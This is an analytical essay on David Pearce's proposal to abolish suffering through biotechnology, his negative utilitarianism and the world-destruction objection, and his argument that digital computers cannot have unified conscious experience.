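# David Pearce on abolishing suffering and on superintelligence

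## The proposal to end suffering through biotechnology

David Pearce is a British philosopher who argues that humanity can and should use biotechnology to end all involuntary suffering, in people and every other creature that can feel it. He calls this program the abolitionist project. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), an online manifesto, he predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would end suffering over the next thousand years or so. He later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted the use of technology to enhance human beings.

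Hedonic tone is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, and hedonic zero is the neutral point between the two. A person's hedonic set-point is the level of well-being to which they tend to return after good or bad events. In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a talk on his website HedWeb, Pearce cites twin studies as evidence that the set-point is partly heritable. He expects little from prosperity or political reform because people adjust to better circumstances and drift back to where they were. He proposes raising the set-point itself so that people live on what he calls gradients of bliss, with well-being that varies between good and better and never falls below hedonic zero. The variation would provide the signals that pain and pleasure provide now.

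### The argument

The manifesto's case comes down to four claims:

1. Suffering has a biological basis.
2. That basis evolved because it helped genes to spread.
3. Biotechnology can replace it with something that does the same work and feels better.
4. So keeping suffering becomes a choice, and anyone who wants to keep it owes a reason.

Pearce's least controversial claim is the biological one that changing brain chemistry can change mood, which hardly anyone now doubts. One of his examples comes from a US tuberculosis sanatorium in the early 1950s, where doctors gave veterans iproniazid, a drug that slows the breakdown of serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline. After a few weeks many of the men felt exceptionally happy, though most had not been depressed before, and the effect did not fade while they kept taking the drug. People recovering from tuberculosis have other reasons to be cheerful,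 so the anecdote is weaker evidence than Pearce would like.

Pearce explains fear, sadness, jealousy and anxiety as states that helped our ancestors leave descendants. In HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* he extends the account to depression: in a group with a pecking order, low spirits made a weaker animal yield when asserting itself would have done it more harm. He also writes that happy, unanxious creatures on the savannah tended to lose out to rivals or predators. But being eaten is bad for the creature as well as for its genes. The general account is plausible, but it doesn't show that suffering is useless to the sufferer, only that natural selection would have kept it either way.

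Pearce's proposal depends mostly on the claim that something better can replace suffering. He holds that an intelligent creature needs to know what is going better and what is going worse, and that differences in hedonic tone carry this information whatever the absolute level. He points to people who already live far from the middle of the scale. Some are depressed nearly all their lives and guide their behavior by how miserable they feel. A much smaller number are "hyperthymic", meaning that they are always very happy by ordinary standards, though happier at some times than at others, and are energetic and responsive without being manic.

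Suppose a woman's mood ranges from −5 to +5, with a toothache at −5, an ordinary afternoon at 0 and an evening with old friends at +5. If every value rose by 10, the toothache would feel like +5, the afternoon like +10 and the evening like +15. She would still prefer the evening to the afternoon by the same margin, and she would still have a reason to see the dentist, but her worst hours would feel as good as her best hours used to. In HedWeb (2026), a page of his recent posts, Pearce compares such a life to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout.

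Adding a constant to the value of every experience preserves choices between experiences of the same length, but it can change choices between an experience and no experience at all. The woman would rather sleep through the afternoon than spend it with a toothache at −5, but she would rather stay awake if the toothache were at +5. Any behaviour that depends on desperately wanting a feeling to stop would need a substitute for that motive. No one knows whether biology can add a constant, either. A genetic change might narrow the range as it raises it, for example to between +9 and +11. The toothache and the party would then differ by only two points, which could easily be lost in noise. Hyperthymic people are decent evidence that something like the shift is possible for mood, but not for pain, since they still get toothache.

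If the replacement works, some form of the moral conclusion is hard to resist. Power recalls in the 2006 magazine article *The End of Suffering* that Zurich once outlawed anaesthesia on the ground that pain was a natural curse for original sin. Pearce expects today's defences of emotional pain to sound just as quaint one day. Once parents can choose their children's genes, leaving them to chance is also a decision. That puts the burden of proof on people who want to preserve suffering, although they may be able to meet it.

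Pearce described the science in the manifesto as "hand-waving" and warned that its details and dates might well be wrong. In a blog post, *The Abolitionist Project*, Pearce (2009) credited Lewis Mancini with publishing the first scientifically literate blueprint for a world without suffering, in 1990. He wrote that technology could in theory end suffering in two or three centuries, but that human societies would probably take longer. He added that the last unpleasant experience on Earth would probably be a minor pain in some obscure marine invertebrate.

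### Electrodes, drugs and genes

Pearce considers three ways of lifting hedonic tone. The crudest is to run a current through the brain's reward centres. In the 1950s James Olds and his colleagues put a wire into a rat's brain and gave the rat a lever that delivered a brief pulse. With the wire in the most rewarding spots, rats pressed the lever up to 10,000 times an hour, kept going for a day and a night without rest, and crossed an electrified grid to reach it. Pearce concludes that pleasure itself never grows stale, even though every particular source of it does. He adds that the dopamine circuits involved may produce wanting more than liking, in which case the rats may not have enjoyed each pulse they worked for.

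Pearce rejects brain electrodes as a general solution. The uniform bliss they produce doesn't rise when things go well or dip when they go badly, so it removes the information that gradients of bliss would preserve. People in that state would also have no wish to raise children, so natural selection would work against the practice.

Drugs could do better, and Pearce wants long-acting ones whose effects build over weeks, because fast-acting drugs encourage bingeing. But he regards drugs as a stopgap, objecting in *The Genomic Bodhisattva* (2010) that they could hardly abolish all pain unless we medicated our children from birth.

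Genetic change would make a high set-point the default, and edits to eggs, sperm or embryos would pass it on to later generations. People would still have ups and downs, but around a much higher baseline. They could also keep most of their preferences, so someone who likes Mozart more than Beethoven could go on doing so. Pearce also favors genetic change because he thinks parents will soon select their children's genes anyway, and most would rather have a happy child, so the project could advance without anybody adopting his ethics.

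The drawback of genetically changing a child's hedonic set-point is that the child can't reverse it, whereas a patient can stop taking a drug. Pearce grants that drugs are easier to reverse. He answers the consent objection by arguing that every child conceived through sexual reproduction is already an untested genetic experiment. That is true, but parents who conceive naturally aren't introducing a change that nobody has lived with before.

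### What pain and low mood are for

An obvious objection is that pain keeps us alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave Power the standard example of a hand on a hot stove. Without pain, some other system would have to pull the hand back just as fast. Bostrom doesn't oppose the project and thinks it is feasible in the long run, given enough wisdom. Pearce agrees with him that anything that removes pain must also replace its protective function.

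People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves without noticing, because no other signal replaces it. The gene SCN9A encodes NaV1.7, a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerves rely on. In *Nature* in 2006, James Cox and colleagues described six people from three families in northern Pakistan who had two broken copies of the gene and had never felt pain. All six had injured their lips or tongue by biting them in early childhood, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had fractures or bone infections that were found only later, because of a painless limp or an unused limb. The boy who first drew the team's attention used to put knives through his arms for street audiences, and died in his early teens after jumping off a roof.

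This is strong evidence against eliminating pain but much weaker evidence against Pearce's proposal, because he also calls the condition dangerous and potentially lethal in *Compassionate Biology*, a 2016 essay from BLTC, the organisation through which he publishes. For the near term, he favours other variants of SCN9A that give people high pain tolerance and let them otherwise function normally.

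The person closest to his ideal is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whom Abdella Habib and colleagues described in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in 2019. At 66 she needed almost no pain relief after a hand operation that is usually very painful, and she had the lowest possible scores on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. The team found that she had a common variant that weakens FAAH, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like molecule the body makes. She also had a rare deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring stretch, FAAH-OUT.

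But Cameron is only one person, and doctors noticed her because she was unusual. Researchers can't tell from her case alone how much is due to either variant, the rest of her genome or her life experience. She has also cut and burned herself without noticing, and has reported memory lapses. Pearce suspects that more people like her exist but have never come forward because they think their mood is normal. He may be right, and studying a few dozen such people would teach us far more than studying one.

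Drugs aimed at the same targets have mostly had disappointing results. In 2012 Huggins and colleagues gave people with arthritic knees a compound that blocked more than 96% of FAAH activity. It relieved their pain no better than a placebo, while naproxen, an ordinary painkiller, worked. In a French trial in January 2016, one healthy volunteer died and others were hospitalized after taking a different FAAH inhibitor, BIA 10-2474, though later laboratory work suggested that its effects on other enzymes were responsible. McDonnell and colleagues reported in 2018 that a NaV1.7 blocker did not relieve diabetic nerve pain significantly better than a placebo. So far nobody has reproduced Cameron's experience by copying part of her chemistry, but this doesn't rule out a genetic route, because someone who carries a variant from conception may develop differently from an adult who takes a drug for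 two weeks.

Another problem is that low mood may be useful. Bostrom warned that even hatred, jealousy and sadness have natural functions, and that carelessly reducing them could leave a sterile society. Bruce Charlton, an evolutionary psychiatrist, told Power that a society of perfectly happy citizens would probably lose out to one whose people gave up present happiness for wealth or status. Pearce replied that happiness goes with assertiveness and drive, and that subordinate rats on Prozac stop letting other rats push them around. Charlton accepted that happy people are often driven, but still thought that a society which tuned its citizens for drive would beat one which tuned them for happiness. Pearce's rat example doesn't really answer him, because it concerns lifting animals out of misery and is weak evidence about life at a hedonic level of +15.

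### Editing embryos

Even if researchers found a good set of variants, they would still have to get them into an embryo. Jerabek, Kim and colleagues came closer to this than earlier researchers in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, a June 2026 preprint. The older CRISPR–Cas9 method cuts both strands of the DNA, and early human embryos repair such cuts badly, often losing pieces of chromosome. A base editor nicks one strand and changes a single letter. The team, from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University, used base editing on PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and on two genes for fetal haemoglobin.

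Of 77 cells from 13 embryos, 61% had the PCSK9 edit on both copies of the gene, 23% on one copy and 16% on neither. When the team injected the editor into fertilised eggs as a protein, 8 of 25 embryos reached the later stages of development before implantation, compared with none of 19 when they injected it as messenger RNA.

In June the team reported no large deletions, and Pearce said he looked forward to "a base-edited biosphere". The evidence on safety then got worse. By the time the study appeared in *Nature* in September, the team had found some large deletions, though far fewer than with CRISPR, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). With one of the two guide molecules, the editor also changed an unintended site in about 37% of the DNA reads. Seven of the nine embryos that Jerabek and colleagues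 checked for mosaicism had different edits in different cells. Clinics test an embryo by sampling its outer cells, which don't form the fetus, so testing a mosaic embryo can give the wrong result for the child. Egli says nobody can currently use the technique safely in patients.

Mood is a much harder target than cholesterol. In the same HedWeb posts, Pearce suggests that changing a dozen or so genes, including SCN9A, FAAH, SLC6A4 and BDNF, could make unpleasant experiences far less distressing. If each of twelve edits changed both copies of its gene in 61% of cells, the Columbia figure, and did so independently of the others, fewer than 3 cells in 1,000 would carry all twelve. Better editing tools will raise that share, but a bigger concern is whether these are the right genes. In 2019 Border and colleagues used very large samples to test 18 genes that researchers had long linked to depression,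 including SLC6A4 and BDNF, and found that as a group they were no more associated with depression than other genes. Hundreds of variants seem to contribute, each by a tiny amount.

Single genes also tend to have several effects. NaV1.7 is found in the smell-sensing nerves of the nose as well as in pain nerves, and Pearce notes that the variants that dull pain also dull smell. He concedes that traits with many genes and genes with many effects are both "huge challenges". Regulation is another obstacle. Jerabek and colleagues cite advice from the US National Academies that heritable editing should introduce only variants that are both natural and common. Cameron's deletion is natural but extremely rare.

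### Predators and gene drives

Pearce's project covers all sentient life, and most sentient creatures are wild animals. BLTC's *Reprogramming Predators* (2009, updated 2015) begins with farming, where cheap cultured meat would let people stop killing animals for food. Predators such as lions would still kill prey in the wild, and one option Pearce takes seriously is to give carnivores long-acting contraceptives and let them die out. Contraception would be used more selectively on their prey so that prey numbers don't explode. He notes that managers of South Africa's Kruger National Park have used contraceptives on elephants in preference to culling.

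The other option is to keep the lions and change them. Pearce imagines feeding predators cultured meat and either altering their behaviour genetically or fitting them with implants that track them and reward them for leaving other animals alone. As evidence that a lion could live this way, he cites Kamunyak, a Kenyan lioness who adopted baby oryxes at least six times between 2002 and 2004 and protected them from other predators. An official at the time attributed her behaviour to a mental aberration. Pearce argues that lions already have a nurturing instinct, which engineers could redirect.

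Implants and contraceptives have to be given to each animal individually, which is unworkable for mice and even more so for insects. Gene drives changed Pearce's view of what was affordable. Normally a parent passes a given gene variant to about half its offspring. A gene drive cuts the matching chromosome at the same spot, the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across, and nearly all the offspring inherit it. If a fraction *p* of the gene copies in a population carry the drive, then after one generation of random mating the fraction is 1 − (1 − *p*)². Assuming that the copying never fails and the drive does its carriers no harm, a drive that starts at 1% passes 99% in nine generations, whereas ordinary inheritance would keep it at about 1%.

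In *Compassionate Biology*, Pearce proposes using gene drives to spread low-pain variants of SCN9A through whole species. He estimates that this would cost about $10,000 per species and several hundred million dollars for a happy biosphere, and that it would take two or three years for a fast-breeding insect, two or three decades for a small vertebrate and two or three centuries for elephants. The total cost seems to come from multiplying $10,000 by 50,000 vertebrate species, which would leave out insects. It also can't include much of the testing and monitoring that he says would have to come first.

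Ecologists have good reasons to object. Kevin Esvelt, a pioneer of gene drives, told Scientific American that it was too early to build such a drive even for conservation, because we don't know enough. Some drives could spread through an entire species and be hard to reverse. Pearce accepts much of this. He wants contained field trials of animals that carry the low-pain variant without the drive, and a second drive in reserve to undo the first. He also admits that if low pain makes animals even slightly less fit, natural selection will eventually break the drive, and somebody will have to release a new one. His project would therefore need permanent management rather than a single $10,000 repair.

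One objection is that helping wild animals only produces more of them to starve. Pearce answers that people once made the same argument against famine relief, where the solution was to combine food aid with family planning. He would do the equivalent with contraception for animals. This is a fair answer about population numbers, but it doesn't address the broader objection from a writer at The New Atlantis, who argued that reprogramming something as complex as the biosphere would destroy it, even if the result somewhat resembled what came before.

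Other critics say that a lion that doesn't hunt is no longer a lion. Pearce finds this close to ridiculous when the change is only to mood or pain, since nobody thinks an unusually cheerful person is less than human. As for hunting, he asks why it is wrong to change a creature's nature if that nature is to cause terrible suffering. We already stop lions that eat people, and he argues that a zebra can suffer as much as a toddler can. To those who call the plan hubris, he replies that it would hardly be humble to walk past a drowning toddler.

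The toddler comparison has force because anyone who would save the child needs to explain why the zebra is different, and "it's natural" is a poor explanation. But a rescuer at a pond knows that pulling the child out will help, while someone who releases a gene drive into the savannah doesn't know that it will. Pearce's demand for pilot studies and reversal drives suggests that he recognizes this uncertainty.

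## Negative utilitarianism, the world-destruction objection and Pearce's influence

People can support the abolitionist project for the same reason they support anaesthesia, without holding any unusual moral theory. Pearce's own reason is more radical. He is a negative utilitarian, so he thinks our overriding moral duty is to minimize suffering. EA Forum's *Negative utilitarianism*, an entry in a wiki for effective altruists, gives the standard definition, that an act is right if and only if it leads to less suffering than any alternative. Classical utilitarians count happiness and suffering equally and want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. Suffering-focused ethics is the wider family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering, and many people who hold such views also value happiness or fairness for its own sake.

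Negative utilitarians disagree about how much happiness counts. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), distinguished four versions:

- **Absolute:** only suffering counts.
- **Lexical:** happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight.
- **Lexical threshold:** happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but there is some amount of suffering that no happiness can outweigh.
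- **Weak:** happiness can always outweigh suffering, but at a poor rate of exchange, such as ten units of happiness for one of suffering.

Suppose a city of a million joyful people could exist only if one of them pricked a thumb on a thorn. An absolute or lexical negative utilitarian would think it better to have no city. A threshold negative utilitarian could accept the thorn but might reject the city if it required a child to be tortured. A weak negative utilitarian might accept even the torture if the city were big enough.

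In a 2025 interview, Pearce described himself as a lexical negative utilitarian and said that happiness matters only when choosing between outcomes with equal suffering. He said he would "walk away from Omelas", the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on one child's misery. Ord had classified him as a threshold negative utilitarian because Pearce wrote that no amount of happiness could justify Auschwitz, but that claim is consistent with either view.

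Ord has a good argument against the threshold view, even though it looks more reasonable. Suppose a thousand pains are ranked from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If every pain is at most twice as bad as the one below it, the agony is at most 2⁹⁹⁹ times as bad as the pinprick, which is a huge but finite multiple. Since some happiness can outweigh a pinprick, enough happiness could outweigh the agony too, provided that happiness keeps adding up. If the agony is instead infinitely worse than the pinprick, some pain in the ranking must be infinitely worse than the one below it, which feels almost the same.

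Pearce's lexical view needs no such jump, but it commits him to giving up the city because of the thorn. In BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument* (2005), he acknowledged that sacrificing the world to avert a pinprick "violates our deepest moral intuitions". He added that natural selection shaped those intuitions to spread our genes, so they may be poor guides to ethics. But natural selection also shaped our horror of agony, which he trusts. He would probably answer that we know how bad agony is by feeling it. That's fair, but we can't learn from feeling agony how to weigh it against another person's joy.

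Pearce often leaves negative utilitarianism out of his advocacy. He told his 2025 interviewer that discussing it distracts from the abolitionist project and may harm it, because the conversation soon turns to destroying the world. People of many religious and secular outlooks can support the project. He pointed to the World Health Organization's commitment to "complete physical, mental and social well-being" and to Isaiah's prophecy of a world without predators.

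In the 2005 essay he went further, arguing that the best strategy for negative utilitarians was not to preach under that name and to openly give weight to other people's positive values. He has hardly hidden his own view, having published it for decades, but a prospective supporter still has reason to ask about the underlying theory. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, a page on a website with Pearce's contact address, describes the theory's policy implications as no less "totalitarian" than those of communism or fascism, though vastly more compassionate.

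### The world-destruction objection

The philosopher Karl Popper had proposed that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering for all, in place of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), replied with a story about a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race. His argument runs as follows:

1. An act is right if and only if it leads to less suffering than any alternative.
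2. If people go on living, some of them will suffer.
3. The ruler can kill everyone instantly and painlessly.
4. So using the weapon would lead to less suffering than leaving it alone, and the ruler has a duty to use it.
5. But using it would be wicked.
6. So the first premise is false.

Smart's version leaves out other animals. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals to suffer and nobody left to help them. If every animal died, creatures that suffer might evolve again. Later versions avoid these problems by supposing that the weapon permanently ends all sentient life. A negative utilitarian then has to say that no such weapon could exist or that using it would be right.

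Smart also denied that the killing would have to be painless. He wrote that the toothache and illness ahead of a man will usually far outweigh the brief misery of a dagger in the back. He thought a negative utilitarian would have to regard murder as a benefit to the victim, and could object only to its effects on other people. Those effects might be manageable if the state licensed the killings.

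According to Ord, Popper accepted that the world-destruction conclusion would follow if minimizing suffering were the test of right action, but said he had meant the principle only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. Pearce can't give that reply, because he does treat minimizing suffering as the test of right action.

### Pearce's replies

In the BLTC Research essay, Pearce argued that a negative utilitarian need not favour ending all sentient life, since nobody could plan and carry it out painlessly when even contemplating it would cause distress. This reply is weak because his theory requires only that the act cause less suffering than the alternative, and he expects suffering to last for at least several more centuries. Even a year of dread for everyone alive would probably involve less suffering than that. Smart had already made the same point about a single victim in his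 dagger example.

His better reply is that the option doesn't exist. In 2005 he called collective global suicide impossible and doubted that anyone would ever build a doomsday device. A negative utilitarian has a duty to oppose a plan that is certain to fail if plotting it would only cause more suffering. In 2025 he put it more briefly, saying "the world has no OFF switch". A utilitarian judges an act against the alternatives actually available, so Pearce can consistently say that it would be wrong for anyone today to try.

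It doesn't answer Smart, though, whose ruler does have the weapon. In the 2005 essay, Pearce writes of that case that if the destruction could be painless, a negative utilitarian is "logically compelled to accept this consequence". In the 2025 interview he disclaimed any wish to plot Armageddon, but still held that non-existence would have been better than life as evolution made it. He said "sad to say" before dismissing one imagined physical means of ending everything as science fiction. Pearce therefore denies that advocating or attempting the act would be wise, or that anyone now has a duty to do it, but he doesn't deny that it would be right if somebody could really do it.

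The practical reply also became harder to maintain after Pearce (2012) warned in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that idealists are more likely to wipe out humanity than misanthropes, death cults or unstable dictators. These idealists included compassionate negative utilitarians with skills in bioweapons, nanorobotics or artificial intelligence, who "may quite conceivably take direct action". He gave this as a reason to change human nature, since people who loved their lives would have no such motive.

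A small group can't be both a serious threat to humanity and certain to fail. A negative utilitarian can still reply that an attempt would very probably fail, would cause enormous suffering and would wreck the only civilization that might end suffering for good. Those are strong reasons against trying, and negative utilitarians should accept them. But they depend on the facts, whereas most people think killing everyone would be wrong whatever the facts were.

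Another reply does challenge the claim that the act would be right. If humanity survives, it might one day rescue suffering creatures elsewhere in the universe, so ending life here could leave more suffering overall. Simon Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019) traces this argument partly to Pearce's 1995 manifesto. The argument works if such creatures exist, we can reach them and we would help. Knutsson also raises the opposite possibility, that spacefaring humans would multiply suffering beyond Earth, and nobody has good evidence about which is more likely.

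Finally, Pearce says that his project would meet the demands of negative utilitarianism without killing anyone. He argues that negative utilitarians should want superhuman bliss, because they want to prevent boredom, disappointment and even the faintest regret that life isn't better. That explains why he wouldn't destroy a finished paradise, but not why a ruler should wait for one, and Pearce grants that "omnicide is easier than genetically reprogramming the biosphere". A negative utilitarian who wants to reject the conclusion outright probably has to change the theory. Matti Häyry does this in *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) by revising the older versions, which relied on a hedonistic theory of value.

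### The charge against classical utilitarianism

Pearce's most effective reply to his critics is that the objection also applies to classical utilitarianism. In the 2005 essay he imagined a godlike classical utilitarian who adds up all the pleasure and pain in the world and finds them exactly balanced. One more pinprick would then make destroying everything the better choice.

By 2012 Pearce had a more striking case, which he calls a "utilitronium shockwave". Utilitronium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce the greatest possible pleasure. A classical utilitarian who cares about the future as much as the present seems to have a duty to convert all accessible matter and energy into it, including the matter in us. Once suffering has ended, a negative utilitarian has no further duties and can leave a happy civilization alone, but a classical utilitarian would have to replace it with something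 that contains more pleasure.

Knutsson illustrated the comparison with a world without suffering that contains ten billion people, each with a lifetime well-being of 80 units, for a total of 800 billion. If somebody could painlessly kill them all and create beings with a total of 801 billion, classical utilitarianism implies that doing so would be right, while a negative utilitarian would see no gain in it.

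In some cases, only classical utilitarianism recommends killing everyone. Suppose humanity's future would contain 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, and a replacement population would have 300 and 90. Replacing us would raise the balance from 60 to 210, so a classical utilitarian should do it, but a negative utilitarian should refuse because suffering would more than double. Knutsson finds the classical verdict worse, since killing to prevent something terrible usually seems less objectionable than killing to create more of something good.

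A classical utilitarian might answer that replacing humanity needs exotic technology, whereas negative utilitarianism recommends using Smart's weapon in the world as it is. This difference holds only if life is good on balance. Two experts whom Knutsson quotes rated the lives of caged laying hens at −8 and −7 on a scale from −10 to 10, and he adds that wild animals often starve or die young. If animals' misery outweighs human happiness and always will, classical utilitarianism also favours using the weapon.

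In its *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, quotes the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, as accepting that many common objections to the theory have counterparts against classical utilitarianism. Gustafsson offered new counterexamples that he thinks have no such counterpart, but the center disputes that.

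Pearce has shown that his critics have a similar problem, but this doesn't solve his own. His counter-charge succeeds against anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism in favor of classical utilitarianism only because of Smart's argument. It doesn't answer someone who rejects both theories because they think people have a right not to be killed.

Ord also has an objection that doesn't involve killing. People often accept some suffering for happiness, as when they sprint for a bus to get to the theatre or stay hungry to see the end of a film. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 units of happiness, with both measured by their effect on each person's well-being. A lexical negative utilitarian must say this trade makes things worse, even though it leaves everyone better off in their own view.

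Knutsson can answer this because he holds that no experience has a positive hedonic tone, and that what people call pleasure is relief from something worse. On that view there are no 10 units to gain. Pearce can't use this answer, because he thinks that positive experience is real and that our descendants could enjoy far more of it than we can imagine. The more wonderful he makes the future sound, the stranger it is that none of that joy could justify a hungry hour at the cinema. He could reply that natural selection biases us towards accepting such trade-offs, and no doubt it does, but that doesn't show they are bad.

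### Influence on transhumanism and suffering-focused ethics

Pearce's clearest institutional legacy is the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, which he and Nick Bostrom founded in 1998. The Transhumanist Declaration of the same year advocates "the well-being of all sentience", including humans, non-human animals and artificial intellects. The clause sounds like Pearce, but he wrote the declaration with Bostrom and about twenty other people, so it is evidence that he belonged to the group that adopted the principle, not that he proposed it.

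His links with later organizations are looser. An undated list on the EA Forum wiki names him as director of bioethics at Invincible Wellbeing and as an adviser to the Qualia Research Institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's team page included him in May 2021, and he joined the Qualia Research Institute's board of advisers that year, but he may no longer advise either group. Being an adviser also doesn't mean that anyone took his advice.

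Citations are better evidence of Pearce's influence. Knutsson set out five world-destruction arguments and cited Pearce as a source for three of them. One concerns a paradise that still contains a little suffering, and another concerns a perfect paradise that somebody could replace with a slightly better one. For the third, in which new beings replace everyone on Earth, Knutsson also cited a 1984 paper by Dale Jamieson, so Pearce wasn't the first to use replacement against utilitarians. Ord wrote his essay for friends in effective altruism who were tempted by negative utilitarianism, and he chose Pearce as his example of a threshold view.

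Magnus Vinding edited a collection of Pearce's writings, *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017). The book is direct evidence that Vinding took Pearce's work seriously, though not that he owes his ethics to it. He later co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which has published the *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, which accuses Ord of misrepresenting both Popper and negative utilitarianism. Brian Tomasik, a co-founder of the group that became the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote an essay called *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*, so he had clearly engaged with Pearce's program but had other priorities.

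There is more evidence that Lukas Gloor, another researcher associated with that group, agrees with Pearce than that Pearce influenced him. In 2017 Gloor defended tranquilism, the view that a state free of any craving for change is as good as a state can be. He and Pearce both give priority to reducing suffering, but Pearce also wants everyone to have ever more intense happiness, which a tranquilist has no reason to seek for its own sake. Knutsson groups Gloor's idea with those of Epicurus and Schopenhauer, which predate Pearce.

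Academic philosophers had also reached similar conclusions before the manifesto appeared. In a separate reply to Ord, Knutsson points to Joseph Mendola, who proposed in 1990 that we should judge actions by their worst possible outcomes and try to improve the worst moment of experience in the world. Pearce did much to connect such ideas with biotechnology and spread them online, but he didn't invent the ethics, and many people in the field could have arrived at it without him.

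### The disagreement over digital minds

The Center on Long-Term Risk's main purpose is to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Much of the research concerns digital minds. Software is easy to copy, so if programs can suffer, a future civilization could create far more suffering than all the animals that have ever lived have experienced. Pearce thinks digital computers can never feel pain, because on his theory they can never have a unified experience.

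This disagreement changes what a negative utilitarian should think about human extinction. Knutsson reports that Tomasik regards artificial general intelligence, a system with at least human-level ability across many areas, as the only known technology that is highly likely to kill everyone if anything does. Such a system might then spread through space in search of resources and create vast numbers of sentient beings. Suffering could grow enormously, so a negative utilitarian would have a strong reason to prevent that kind of extinction.

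If digital systems can't suffer, that reason largely disappears. Machines that killed every animal and then filled the galaxy with computers would leave no suffering, at least in the places they reached. Pearce drew this conclusion himself in 2025, saying that if the people who expect AI to kill everyone are right, the world's last unpleasant experience is close, and machine superintelligence would fit neatly with traditional negative utilitarianism. He thinks that, "sadly", they are wrong. His theory of consciousness therefore makes the world-destruction objection harder for him to answer than for Tomasik, who can say that the most likely cause of extinction would make things worse.

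S-risk researchers don't have to be sure that programs can suffer. If, for illustration, there were a 10% chance that they can, and the future would hold a thousand digital minds for every biological one, the expected number of digital minds able to suffer would be a hundred times the number of biological minds. To set the problem aside, Pearce would need to be extremely confident that programs can't suffer. He accepts that he might be mistaken, and says that the abolitionist project as he conceives it "would be transformed" if he were. He also thinks that an experiment on the brain could settle the question.

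## Why Pearce holds that digital computers cannot be conscious

Pearce thinks that animal brains are capable of phenomenal binding and digital computers aren't. Phenomenal binding is the joining of separately processed features into a unified experience. For example, when someone watches a red ball roll across a table, neurons in different parts of the brain detect its colour, edges and motion, but the person sees one moving red ball, on a table, in a room, and hears it roll at the same time.

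Brain damage can partly disrupt binding. People with simultanagnosia see only one object at a time, so they might see the ball or the table but not both. People with akinetopsia, or motion blindness, would see the ball in one place and then in another without seeing it move. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism* (2014, updated 2016), Pearce imagines a grazing animal that has both disorders and is facing a pride of lions. It sees only one lion, which appears closer each time. He thinks the animal would still have a huge advantage over a herd whose members couldn't bind anything.

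The disorders are good evidence that binding is useful, but they don't establish what produces it. Damage to particular areas of the brain causes them, which fits an explanation based on ordinary neural connections at least as well as a more exotic one.

### Non-materialist physicalism

Physics describes what things do. It defines an electron's charge, for example, by how the electron attracts and repels other charges. This leaves open what an electron is in itself, as Bertrand Russell and Arthur Eddington argued early in the twentieth century. Most people assume that the answer has nothing to do with experience.

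Pearce's non-materialist physicalism is the view that physics describes everything that exists and that the intrinsic nature of what it describes is experience. His main reason is that our own minds are the only part of the physical world we know from the inside, and we find experience there. If he is right, nobody has to explain how matter without feeling produces feeling.

This is an elegant answer to a very hard problem, but it generalises to hydrogen atoms from a small sample, human minds. Pearce also concedes that we have no "Rosetta Stone" for working out from the equations which experience a given physical state would be. He said in an interview (Vinding 2021, *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*) that he doesn't know whether the view is true.

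Even if it is true, it doesn't explain how separate specks of experience could form one mind. Suppose that each of the brain's 86 billion neurons had its own speck of experience, with one neuron experiencing redness and another movement. No one would see a ball. The psychologist William James called such specks "mind-dust". Pearce compares them to a crowd of people who each feel a pinprick without forming one giant mind in agony. He calls a system that has the specks but no unity a "micro-experiential zombie", and thinks that a person in dreamless sleep is roughly one.

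### The argument against digital minds

Pearce's argument needs two ideas from quantum mechanics. A superposition is a weighted combination of different possible states of a system, such as an electron's spin being both up and down, and physicists treat it as one state rather than two. Decoherence is the process by which contact with the surroundings rapidly destroys observable quantum interference in a system, so that it behaves like an everyday object. The argument then runs:

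1. A mind needs phenomenal binding.
2. Separate classical parts can't bind, however much they communicate.
3. Brains bind through quantum superposition, because a superposition is a single state and not a collection of parts.
4. Digital computers work only because decoherence keeps their bits separate, each definitely a 1 or a 0.
5. So digital computers have no unified experience, whatever they say or do.

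Pearce uses the term "digital zombie" for a computer that behaves intelligently without unified experience. He applies it to language models and even to a perfect simulation of a human brain on a digital computer. He allows that the machine's smallest parts may have experience. But he argues that even if every 1 and 0 were a tiny "pixel" of experience, the pixels would remain separate when the program ran.

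The conclusion doesn't strictly depend on the claim about superposition in brains, which Pearce uses to explain why we aren't zombies too. Vinding similarly says that someone could be unsure about quantum coherence and still doubt that today's computers support unified minds. But that person would need some other physical basis for the unity of our own experience. If brains turn out to work classically at every level that matters, the argument fails, because classical parts can then bind, as they do in us.

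The claim that a mind needs binding is fairly safe, though it may matter less to ethics than Pearce supposes. A speck of pain that belonged to no larger mind would presumably still be bad, and a lexical negative utilitarian can't dismiss it as too small to matter. Pearce's guess, as he told Vinding, is that bound pain and pleasure depend on the chemistry of carbon and liquid water, and he would be surprised if they didn't. This suggests that he doesn't expect to find pain in silicon either.

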